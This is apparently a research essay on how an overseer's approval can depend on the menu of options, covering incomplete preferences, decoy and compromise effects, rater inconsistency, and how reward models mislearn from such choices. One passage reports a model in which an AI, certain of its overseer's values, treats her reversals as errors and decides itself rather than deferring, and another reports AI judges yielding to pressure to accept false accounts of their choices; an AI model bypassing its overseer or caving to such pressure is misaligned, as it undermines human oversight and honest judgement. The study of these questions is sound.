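Filipović would rather stop refining the descriptions and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some domains, where they would still be binding. A developer who took this advice might give each of ten ways of compressing files a single score, if nothing about the menu matters there, and have the AI ask the overseer whenever the list of repairs changes. The developer would not have to find the right features for describing repairs, but someone would still have to judge for which decisions the menu doesn't matter.

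## The view that there is often no single ranking to find

The overseer may not have a single ranking, though defenders of a fixed target assume she has one that mistakes or coarse descriptions have hidden. Her judgement may be incomplete because she cares about several things and has no settled way of trading them off. Or she may form a judgement only when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. An AI could still learn an incomplete judgement if it is stable, but a judgement formed in response to one question may change with the next.

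### Options that nobody can rank

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who must either join the Free French or stay at home with his elderly mother. The student has a good idea of what each choice would achieve, but finds neither better. Nor does he find them equally good. If he did, being able to contribute slightly more to the war would tip the balance towards leaving, and it doesn't. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, and this check is the small improvement test. (A minority think that one option is better and the student just can't tell which, so that a true ranking lies beneath his uncertainty after all.)

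The software overseer could be in a similar position. Suppose she can't say how much risk of a hasty repair is worth accepting to avoid a night of errors, so she ranks neither waiting (W) nor patching (P) above the other. The AI then finds P+, a patch that is the same as P but easier to undo. She prefers P+ to P. If W and P were tied, she would also have to prefer P+ to W, but she still can't rank P+ and W, so W and P aren't tied.

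An AI can handle this by approving every unbeaten option, a rule called maximal choice:

C(S) = {x ∈ S : no y ∈ S beats x}.

| Menu | Options that nothing beats |
|---|---|
| {W, P} | W and P |
| {W, P+} | W and P+ |
| {P, P+} | P+ |
| {W, P, P+} | W and P+ |

The overseer approves both W and P from {W, P}, but when the menu also includes P+, she approves W and rejects P. As with the traveller choosing between Amsterdam, Brussels and Korea, alpha and gamma hold but beta fails, so no set of scores fits her approvals.

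Sen defended maximal choice in his 1997 article on maximization and returned to it in *Reason and Justice*. An optimal option is at least as good as every other, while a maximal option only needs to have no better alternative. The menu {W, P} has two maximal options and no optimal one. An AI that acted only on optimal options would therefore do nothing tonight, which here amounts to waiting.

Incompleteness may also explain the overseer's original approvals. Suppose she can't rank waiting (W) against patching (P) but prefers both to rewriting (R). Nothing beats W on {W, P} or {W, R}, and nothing beats P on {P, R} or {W, P, R}, so all four approvals fit one fixed, incomplete ranking. They appear to violate alpha only if the record shows the option she took but not the other one she would have accepted. On this explanation, the AI can wait or patch on both {W, P} and {W, P, R} without going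 against her judgement.

The AI could check this by asking whether she would have been content with the other option. If she says patching would have been wrong when the only alternative was waiting, a gap in her ranking doesn't explain her approvals, and one of the earlier explanations may be right.

### Choosing by several standards

An overseer may instead have two complete rankings and no rule for combining them. Suppose she ranks the possible repairs once by how well they avoid new damage tonight and again by how long they will last.

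| Standard | Wait | Patch | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding new damage | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Lasting fix | 0 | 4 | 10 |

She might approve every option that comes top by at least one standard. If v₁ and v₂ are the two scores, then

C(S) = {x ∈ S : x has the highest v₁ in S, or the highest v₂ in S}.

In each pair, one option is better by the first standard and the other is better by the second, so she approves both. On the full menu, waiting is best by the first standard and rewriting is best by the second, so she approves those two and rejects patching.

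Alpha holds because an option that scores highest by some standard on a large menu also scores highest by that standard on any smaller menu that contains it. Gamma fails because P beats W as a lasting fix and beats R at avoiding damage, but no single standard puts P ahead of both. So no list of which options beat which can explain her approvals.

Maximal choice gives a different answer with the same scores. It counts one option as beating another only when the first does at least as well by both standards and better by one. By that test, none of the three repairs beats any other, so she should approve them all. The two rules agree on every pair, so an AI could not infer from her judgements of pairs alone whether she would accept patching from the full menu.

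Isaac Levi's work bears on whether it is reasonable to reject patching. Levi, the philosopher who wrote *Hard Choices* (1986), thought that a person with unresolved values should choose only options that are best by some evaluation she has not ruled out. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, he uses second-worst options to argue that we cannot always judge a choice by comparing options two at a time.

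Patching seems to be an option of this kind. If the overseer compromises by giving weight w to avoiding damage and 1 − w to a lasting fix, waiting scores 10w, patching 4 and rewriting 10(1 − w). Patching beats waiting only if w is below 0.4, and beats rewriting only if w is above 0.6. No w meets both conditions, so at least one of the other options always scores higher than patching.

If patching scored 6 by each standard, it would be the best option for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. The rule that an option must come top by one of the two original standards would still reject it. That seems too strict, because patching would be a good compromise. Levi's approach can accept it if she regards those weights as permissible. Alpha still holds by the same argument as before, with each permissible weight counting as a standard.

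### When the overseer must pick one

People who compare AI responses for training usually have to pick the better one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a person who must do this using two standards. The relative weight she gives the standards varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, so her answers sometimes reverse, but only when the standards conflict.

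Suppose the software overseer's weight w follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. She prefers waiting to patching whenever w is above 0.4, which happens about 75% of the time. By symmetry, she prefers rewriting to patching about 75% of the time, and she prefers waiting to rewriting half the time.

A reward model based on the logit formula can fit these pairs perfectly. It scores waiting and rewriting equally and patching about 1.1 lower, which makes the odds three to one against patching when it is paired with either. Applied to the full menu, those scores predict that she will choose patching one time in seven. But she never will, because no value of w makes patching best.

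Forcing the overseer to pick one option can also make an AI less willing to leave decisions to her. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, the AI can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the overseer. If the AI is certain what she values, it treats her reversals as random errors and expects to do better by deciding itself than by risking another error from her. They show that this reason for bypassing a rational overseer disappears if she can answer that two options are incomparable.

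It also matters whether the AI narrows the menu in stages. Benavoli and colleagues describe a common minimal requirement of rational choice called path independence:

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ B).

In words, narrowing part of a menu to its approved options before considering them with the rest should not change which options are approved. Maximal choice and choice by several standards both meet this condition in the examples above. But an AI that keeps only one option at each stage can end up with the original patch, P, even though the improved patch, P+, was on the menu. Starting with {W, P+}, it may keep W because neither option beats the other. It may then compare W with P and keep P for the same reason.

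Wang doubts that current AI agents can recognise hard choices. If an AI combines its objectives into one number, the comparison always produces a winner or a tie. It could instead list the options that no alternative improves on in every respect, but that list would include far too many. In Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, both options would stay on the list because having the cake is better in one respect.

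Simulations by Benavoli and colleagues suggest a partial answer. Their program learned two scores from 100 choices in which a simulated person could accept more than one option, and the scores were accurate enough to reproduce her choices. Scores learned this way can represent two overall judgements, neither of which would rank cake above preventing genocide. The program would then treat a choice as hard only when those judgements disagreed.

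An AI that recognises a hard choice still needs a way to resolve it. Wang argues that people can deliberate and come to prefer one option without learning any new facts, while an AI would probably have to pick arbitrarily or be free to change its own objectives. An approval-directed AI could leave the deliberation to its overseer. This would work for a software fault that can wait an hour, but a self-driving car can't consult anyone each time it trades comfort against risk, and Wang thinks human supervision is insufficient in many such settings.

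### Preferences that form when somebody asks

The two standards in the example are fixed, even though they produce no single ranking. Research in psychology suggests that people often lack even fixed standards before they hear the question. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people sometimes chose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they had rejected. If people were looking up a stored preference, they should have ranked the gambles the same way both times. Slovic later argued that people construct many preferences when asked, using the considerations that seem relevant at the time.

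Political surveys suggest a more extreme possibility, that many respondents have no opinion and answer anyway. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same questions months apart were only weakly correlated on several issues. Researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that the human judgements used in RLHF have the same problems. They sort people's responses into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts, and genuine preferences. To test the scheme, they looked for contradictions in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to two identical replies from the same model to the same prompt.

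| Kind of response | Example from PRISM | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 2% |

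The percentages measure contradictions, so they do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. Classifying a rating as a non-attitude also depends on the researchers' view of what people could reasonably have preferences about. They classify the greeting ratings as a non-attitude because they see no plausible basis for scores that far apart, but a careless rater could have given the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks.

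A search of all of PRISM found 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. Yet the median rater contradicted herself on 56% of her pairs. Both figures can be right only if the people who rated the most pairs were unusually consistent.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. They used it to compare ratings of differently worded requests for the same thing. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across all the pairs they judged equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons.

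They also report that removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6% of cases. Their simulation repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, while drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

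In this simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by how much each person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as cybercrime, relative to random sets of prompts that person had rated. Someone who carefully separated mild requests from dangerous ones within a theme could therefore count as inconsistent. The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so removing the others replaces lenient raters with stricter ones. The result shows that the choice of raters matters a good deal, but not that the people removed had no real preferences. The paper leaves open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

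### Defending a choice one did not make

If people consulted settled preferences when choosing, they should notice when they are told they made the opposite choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people recruited online. Each participant saw 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. After ten of the pairs, the next page showed a response labeled as the participant's choice and asked why they had picked it. In four of those ten cases, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

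Participants objected in only 9% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected. In the original choice blindness experiment, people similarly missed 87% of swaps between photographs of faces.

The explanations they wrote give a more mixed picture.

| Explanation on a swapped trial | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had chosen | 34.5% |
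| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the wrong response. More fitted the participant's real choice, which suggests that many people remembered their reason for it even though they did not report the swap. Others may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, or noticed the error and chosen not to mention it. Wu used AI models to classify the explanations, with manual checks, and suggests having people validate a sample.

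The swaps also came after the participants had chosen, so they do not show that the recorded choices were wrong. Earlier research that Wu cites is better evidence that preferences are constructed, because it suggests that telling people they prefer something can make them more likely to prefer it. People who had accepted a swapped face tended to favour it in later choices, and swapping people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

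Replacing people with AI judges does not remove the problem. Wu had fifteen models, most of them now old, choose between two responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some models seem to have relied on rereading their own explanations. When the first answer gave no reasons for the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, although six models still caught nearly every error. Pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu described the choice correctly but said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91% across the thirteen models with usable results.

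Developers may not notice if unstable judgements get into their data. Wu reversed some of the labels in a standard training set and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of them reduced a small model's accuracy at predicting people's choices by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the small model's scores for preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at about 33%. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, where we would expect people's preferences to be weakest, did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%.

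### How much stability is left?

Ghafouri and colleagues tested repetition and wording, and Wu tested whether people notice a false report of their choice. None of these experiments added or removed a menu option. If people construct preferences from whatever comes to mind, listing a rewrite as an option could well change what the software overseer thinks about, but only experiments that vary the menu can show how often this happens.

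Many judgments in the same data were stable. On the equivalent requests in PluriHarms, the ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of the comparisons. On pairs where the researchers thought one request was clearly more harmful, only 8% of the comparisons reversed that order by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is plainly better than another.

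These easy cases help distinguish incomplete preferences from missing ones. An overseer with two conflicting standards may waver between waiting and patching, but she should always prefer the improved patch to the original, because it is at least as good by both standards. If she wavers there too, she is probably inattentive or has no real view. Competing standards could hardly explain why one PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request to describe children tormenting a cat, but 6 to a request describing worse abuse over several days.

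Even an unstable preference may be worth following. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, we can say that she weakly prefers A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible. They make an exception when the variation depends on something the AI should not learn from, such as the order of the options.

If an overseer's approval depends on the menu, the 75% may reflect which menus she was shown more than what she prefers. Suppose the software overseer always waits when no rewrite is on offer and always patches when one is. If three quarters of the menus in the training data have no rewrite, she waits 75% of the time and appears to weakly prefer waiting. If rewrites later appear on three quarters of the menus, she appears to weakly prefer patching, although her answer to each menu is the same as before.

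## How far human and machine judgements shift with the menu

The software overseer changes its verdicts with the menu. If people rarely did the same, a developer could treat the exceptions as noise and give each option a single score. Psychologists and marketing researchers have measured such shifts since the 1970s, mostly with consumer products. Tests on judgements of AI output are much newer, and most use another AI as the judge.

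### Three context effects

Suppose an office is choosing between a cheap printer (£100, 20 pages a minute) and a fast one (£200, 40 pages a minute). The table shows how the choice tends to be affected when the shop adds a third printer.

| Effect | Printer added | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | £105, 21 pages a minute | The new printer takes buyers mainly from the cheap one |
| Attraction | £220, 35 pages a minute | The fast printer gains buyers, because it is better than the new one in both respects |
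| Compromise | £300, 60 pages a minute | The fast printer gains buyers, because it is now in the middle |

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied the similarity effect in 1972, using choices among gambles and among college applicants. He proposed that people choose by elimination, discarding every option that lacks a feature they want and repeating this with other features until one option is left. Similar options share most of their features, so they tend to survive or drop out together, and when they survive they split the choices between them.

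In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto had students choose among cars, restaurants, beers and other goods. When they added an option that was plainly worse than one of the originals but not the other, more students chose the original that was better than it. Itamar Simonson found in 1989 that people also chose a product more often when a new option made it the middle one, which is called the compromise effect. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. The software overseer's approvals look like a compromise effect, since patching is the middle option once a rewrite is available.

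These effects do not all threaten a fixed ranking. The test is a condition called regularity, which Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, call the weakest consistency requirement for random choice. It states that adding options never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen:

P(x | T) ≤ P(x | S), whenever x ∈ S ⊆ T.

If everyone has a fixed ranking, their choices satisfy alpha, so the share choosing x cannot rise when options are added to the menu. The same holds for how often one person chooses x if their ranking varies for reasons unrelated to the menu.

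The similarity effect changes the odds between two options, which breaks Luce's condition, but neither option's share has to rise. People with fixed rankings can produce this effect, as the dog and cat lovers did when "feline" was added to the list, but fixed rankings cannot explain an attraction or compromise effect in which an option's share goes up.

### Do the effects survive realistic options?

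In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued that the attraction effect depends on describing products entirely with numbers. In their experiments, it typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of a quality score. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect is robust when researchers keep the essential features of the original design. Valkanova and Yordanov accept this reply and note that other researchers have observed the effect in policy choices, in hiring and in frogs.

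Both sides could be right, because numbers make it easy to see that one option is worse than another in every respect. If so, the effect should be stronger when an AI shows its overseer a table of costs, hours and failure rates than when she has to work out for herself which of two long answers is better.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 501 people to make three imaginary purchases of printers, televisions and phone plans from short descriptions of price and quality. One menu had two options, another added an inferior decoy, and a third added an option that made one of the original two the middle choice. The decoy made people more likely to choose the option that beat it (p = 0.01), which violates regularity, but there was no significant compromise effect overall (p = 0.38).

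An unplanned analysis found a compromise effect among people who took longer over their choices. If the effect were due to carelessness, we would expect it to be weaker in this group. Response time is only a rough measure of attention, but the result fits Simonson's finding that the effect was stronger when people expected to explain their choices.

Peng and colleagues also gave the same choices to a "digital twin" of each person, a language model given that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins showed no attraction effect, and they were less likely to choose an option when it was the compromise. They still predicted 59% of people's choices on the menus with a decoy, where guessing would get a third right. A model standing in for an overseer can therefore predict many of her choices even if changes to the menu affect its choices differently from hers.

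### Rating AI answers separately and side by side

Another way to look for menu dependence is to have two answers scored separately, then ask which is better. If seeing the second answer changes what people think of the first, the answer with the higher score may lose the comparison.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared these methods using people and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They reported that the two methods disagreed about 60% of the time. The table breaks down their results by type of disagreement.

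| Scores compared with side-by-side verdicts | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method and a winner by the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreements involved a tie, which is unsurprising when the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 7. People also disagree with one another. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's side-by-side verdicts with the majority verdicts of three other people, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement, and found 62.7% agreement. The human figures in the table give 63% when scored the same way. So changing the method may have caused no more disagreement than changing the person.

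*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a closer match. The strength of people's preference between two answers correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the answers' separate helpfulness scores. When the scores were equal, people still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. Seeing both answers seems to help people tell close ones apart more often than it reverses a clear difference.

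Small differences can still affect which training method looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's separate scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People then judged the picks against a reference model's answers. When they compared answers side by side, using the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over unselected answers, and using the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on scores.

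### AI judges in the overseer's place

AI judges often stand in for the overseer. Bansal and colleagues bought about 71,000 judgements from GPT-3.5 for $750. They also collected 6,000 from people, but considered these too few for training and too costly to expand. They therefore trained both of their reward models only on GPT-3.5's judgements. If an AI judge's verdicts depend on the menu, that dependence can enter the training data even if the overseer's own approval is stable.

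Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily style can mislead AI judges. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. Across four judges, the rewrite reversed the verdict in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, but in 9% when it scored them separately.

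Separate scores could be steadier just because they are less sensitive. When the researchers gave judges two answers that followed formatting instructions equally well, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. Comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, even though the judge could declare a tie. Yet separate scores still registered differences that mattered. In another test, one answer followed every formatting instruction, while the other broke at least one but sounded more assertive. The assertive tone made comparisons much less accurate but had little effect on separate scores.

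*MENLO* found that comparison can also be more accurate than separate evaluation. But on adversarial examples, *The Comparative Trap* (2024) reports scores of about 36 for comparison and 52 for separate evaluation. These results suggest that comparison helps a judge notice differences, including ones it should ignore.

Tripathi and colleagues also changed the menu directly, by having two Llama 3 models rank three answers, A, B and C, and then rank them again with D in place of C. The larger model reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% of cases, and the smaller one in 10.5%. When C or D came first in the list, the rates were 13.5% and 17.0%. Some of these reversals may be random variation, because the test did not measure how often the models reversed A and B when given the same three answers twice.

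A year earlier, Valkanova and Yordanov had found an attraction effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. They asked the models to act as recruiters and choose between applicants with different strengths. In one example, an applicant for a nursing job had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and another had six and three. They then added a decoy with two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care, who had less experience than the first applicant in both but more experience of patient care than the second.

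Results for each set of applicants were averaged over every order in which the applicants could be listed. In all six occupations tested, adding a decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the applicant who beat the decoy. GPT-4 showed a clear effect in five. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. This violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the chance of choosing an existing one, so no mixture of fixed rankings can explain it.

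### A pre-registered test with up to 255 options

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran a much larger test on Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and gives each option a probability. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis before starting, then made 299,463 calls to the model for less than $7.

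Jev had to label 2,500 texts, including customers' questions to a bank and news stories. Each text had one correct label, A. In a preliminary run, the researchers identified the wrong label that Jev considered most likely, B. To measure shifts between them, they used 647 texts for which Jev had given both labels a probability of at least 5%. They looked at the log-odds of A against B:

L(S) = ln(P(A | S) / P(B | S)).

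Luce's condition implies that adding a third label, C, to the list does not change L. The researchers added 0.005 to each probability so that zeros would not break the formula, and they averaged over different orders of the options. Since Jev can give different answers to identical calls, they also ran every menu twice and subtracted the variation between repeats from the squared shift.

The table shows the typical shift in L for the two main sets of texts, the average shift with its direction, and how often Jev's top choice changed for the bank questions. A positive shift favours the correct label.

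| Label added to A and B | Typical shift | Average shift | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
| A random one from the same subject | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| One similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
| One similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| A paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

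A shift of 0.2 changes the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and a shift of 0.5 by about 1.6. Even labels from unrelated subjects, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, caused a shift of at least 0.2, compared with random variation of 0.15 to 0.17 between runs. An irrelevant label sometimes reversed Jev's verdict. Repeating a call with the same menu changed the top choice about 1% of the time.

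Jev showed a similarity effect but no attraction effect. Adding a label similar to B lowered B's probability and shifted the odds towards A, whereas an attraction effect would have raised B's probability. Adding a label similar to A at the end of the list had no detectable average effect.

#### The paraphrase test

Luce's and Tversky's theories predict different results when a paraphrase of B is added to the menu. Before that, A had an average probability of 0.656. If Jev treated the paraphrase as a separate option as strong as B, as Luce's condition requires, A would fall to about 0.49. If Jev chose by elimination, as Tversky's theory describes, the two versions of B would split B's original probability equally and A would stay at 0.656.

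The probability of A fell only slightly, to 0.640, close to Tversky's prediction. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the combined probability of the two versions of B, instead of half. Jev seems to have treated the two labels as overlapping but not equivalent.

#### Longer lists

The shift kept growing as the researchers added labels. With labels from unrelated subjects, it was 0.26 for four options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. A shift of 1.02 could change a probability of 0.70 to anything from 0.46 to 0.86. Accuracy across 1,000 texts fell from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255. Related labels had a smaller effect, with a shift of 0.80 and an accuracy of 83.9% at 255 options.

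Jev's verdicts depended on which options it was choosing from, and extra text alone doesn't explain this. Putting up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions in the same call changed the average probability of A by less than 0.001.

#### One question for each option

The researchers then asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label and chose the label with the highest probability of "yes". These isolated scores almost entirely removed the menu dependence. No addition up to 128 options shifted the log ratio of A's score to B's by more than 0.02.

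Jev was also less accurate with separate questions than when choosing from the list, by 8.7 percentage points. The loss grew with the number of options. At 128 options, Jev was right 69.3% of the time with separate questions and 84.9% with the list. Ties were too rare to explain the difference. One possible reason is that a label's meaning depends partly on the other labels. "Card arrival" might seem to fit a customer who asks when a new card will come, until one sees "delivery estimate" on the same list.

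This result does not prove that separate scoring must be less accurate. The researchers also tested Kev-4B, a small model that scores each label independently. On texts where the choice was close, Kev-4B was right 74.7% of the time with two options, and Jev 72.9%. With 255 options, including many from unrelated subjects, Kev-4B fell to 57.8% and Jev to 62.7%. Jev's task also had correct answers, whereas an overseer's approval may have none beyond her own judgement, so the study cannot show how separate scoring would affect that approval.

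### Adding answers to a list of AI answers

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied a case closer to an overseer's approval by testing judgements of AI answers. Eight language models answered 200 prompts, and four AI judges picked the best answer from lists of two or three. Some lists contained answers from two closely related models and one unrelated model. In others, an answer from another unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related models' answers.

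If near-copies compete mainly with each other, the outsider should do better against a given answer when that answer's relative is also on the list. Across all prompts, adding the relative raised the outsider's log-odds against that answer by an average of 0.10, which increases its odds by about 11%. But when the researchers compared the judges' choices within each prompt, the average shift was only 0.03, and its margin of error included zero. Two of the four judges still showed a clear shift of 0.12.

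Pooling prompts can create a similarity effect by itself. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so each reduces the other's wins even if the judge has a fixed ranking of the answers to each prompt. Much of the pooled effect may therefore occur without any change in how a judge ranks the answers.

Bakshi and colleagues also tested people, using PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found contradictory ratings. People in PRISM saw up to four chatbot answers on one screen. The models were picked at random, so whether an answer appeared beside a close relative was also random. Bakshi and colleagues counted the highest-rated answer as the person's choice and left out menus with a tie for first place.

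A relative that was another version of the same model moved the log-odds towards an outsider by 0.22, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.44. The shift was clear only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1, where it was 0.50. Models of different sizes from the same family showed no clear effect.

Even the shift of 0.22 could have arisen if people's scores did not depend on the menu. People who liked one version's answer more than usual tended to like the other version's too, so the two versions split their supporters. Bakshi and colleagues calculated from the correlation between the ratings that this alone would produce a shift of about 0.20. However, people saw all the answers before rating them, so their scores may still have depended on the menu in ways this test could not detect.

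### Which view do the results support?

The attraction effect is the best evidence that some menu dependence is error. A recruiter learns nothing useful about two applicants from a third who is worse than one of them. Jev's reaction to labels from unrelated subjects is also hard to defend. A developer has good reason to remove effects like these from the judgements before using them.

The compromise effect is less clearly a mistake. It appeared among the people who took longer to choose, and Simonson found it stronger when people expected to justify their choices. A middle option may be easier to defend, but that doesn't make it better. Jev's lower accuracy without the full list better supports the view that approval can reasonably depend on the menu, because it shows that seeing the alternatives can help a judge reach the correct answer.

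Similarity effects give some support to finer descriptions, since a developer could record whether the list includes a near-copy and adjust for it. But Jev's results suggest that a short list of features would miss much of the menu's effect. Random labels typically shifted the log-odds by 0.2, but the average shift was only 0.03 because the shifts went in opposite directions on different texts. A feature such as "an unrelated label is present" could not predict which way Jev would move on a particular text.

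The view that there is often no ranking to find is strongest when the options are close. Bansal and colleagues found that answers that received conflicting verdicts were closer in quality than those that received consistent ones, and Jev's largest measured shifts come from texts on which its judgement was already divided.

Few studies have directly tested how adding options changes people's judgements of AI output. The PRISM analysis comes closest, but it relied on menus that people had already seen, and it looked only for the similarity effect, which can occur even when rankings are fixed. The best human evidence on the attraction and compromise effects still comes from people choosing things like printers and phone plans.

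## What can be learned from menu-dependent approval

A reward model gives each option a single score, even when the overseer's ranking of the options changes with the menu. In that case, the scores may depend more on which menus were in the training data than on what she wants.

### What the logit formula assumes

Standard reward models fit their scores v to people's choices with the logit formula, in which the probability of choosing x from the menu S is e^v(x) divided by the sum of e^v(z) over all z in S. The rest of the menu enters only through the sum, which cancels when we divide the probability of x by the probability of y:

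P(x | S) / P(y | S) = e^(v(x) − v(y)).

The odds between two options are therefore the same on every menu, which is Luce's condition. Training selects the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Every possible set of scores satisfies the condition, so training cannot reveal that it is false.

Xu and colleagues explain the logit formula with dinner recipes. Each recipe has a base score that everyone shares, and each person adds a random amount for personal taste, then picks the recipe with the highest total. If the random amounts follow a particular bell-like curve and are independent across recipes, the formula gives the exact probability that a person picks each recipe. Independence is doubtful, since someone who likes one mushroom risotto more than most people do will probably like another.

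If the formula is right, developers can use comparisons between pairs of options to predict choices from menus of any size. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that, for a fixed list of options, enough of these comparisons determine all the scores, except for a constant that could be added to every score. The comparisons must link all the options, directly or through others.

The software overseer shows what happens when the formula is wrong. She always waits when the menu is {W, P} and always patches when it is {W, P, R}. Suppose the training data contain her choice from the pair a times and her choice from the full menu b times. She never approves rewriting, so training pushes its score down until it hardly affects the predictions. The best fit for the other two scores is then

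v(W) − v(P) = ln(a / b).

The gap between the scores for waiting and patching depends only on how often the developers showed the overseer each menu. Waiting scores 1.1 higher than patching if they showed her three pairs for every full menu, and 1.1 lower if they showed her three full menus for every pair.

### Three good answers against one

Pooling people's choices can mislead a reward model even if everyone has a fixed ranking. In Xu and colleagues' pet example, "dog" gets half the choices from a list of three words and "cat" gets a quarter. A reward model trained on these choices scores "dog" above "cat" by ln 2, or about 0.7, so it predicts that two thirds of people would choose "dog" if offered only those two words. In fact, only half would.

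Xu and colleagues produced a more serious error with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4, which also stood in for the human judges. They told GPT-4 to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time, and it picked the informative answers about 70% of the time, regardless of how many of them were on the list.

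The researchers trained one reward model on 800 lists with one GPT-4 answer and one GPT-3.5 answer, and another on 800 lists with three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer. The first correctly predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs and almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher. The second did worse than guessing and tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher.

The arithmetic is simple if the people who want information are indifferent between the informative answers.

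| List | Share choosing each GPT-4 answer | Share choosing the GPT-3.5 answer | Kind with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4, one GPT-3.5 | 70% | 30% | GPT-4 |
| Three GPT-4, one GPT-3.5 | About 23% | 30% | GPT-3.5 |

The reward model treats the 23% and 30% as evidence about individual answers. It predicts that the concise answer would beat an informative one 56% of the time, although only 30% of people prefer it.

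Xu and colleagues' proof implies that when a list contains two kinds of answer, the reward model favours one kind only if its share of people's choices exceeds its share of the list. GPT-4's answers made up 75% of the longer lists, so winning 70% of the choices wasn't enough. They made up only half of each pair, so there they needed just over 50%.

By this rule, a language model that already writes mostly popular answers can produce misleading training data. Suppose that 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, and that the language model writes this kind 80% of the time. Among lists of four answers that contain both kinds, about 66% of the answers are the popular kind. Since 66% is more than 60%, the reward model scores the unpopular kind higher. In simulations with these proportions, the language model learned to write popular answers when trained on pairs, but unpopular ones when trained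 on longer lists.

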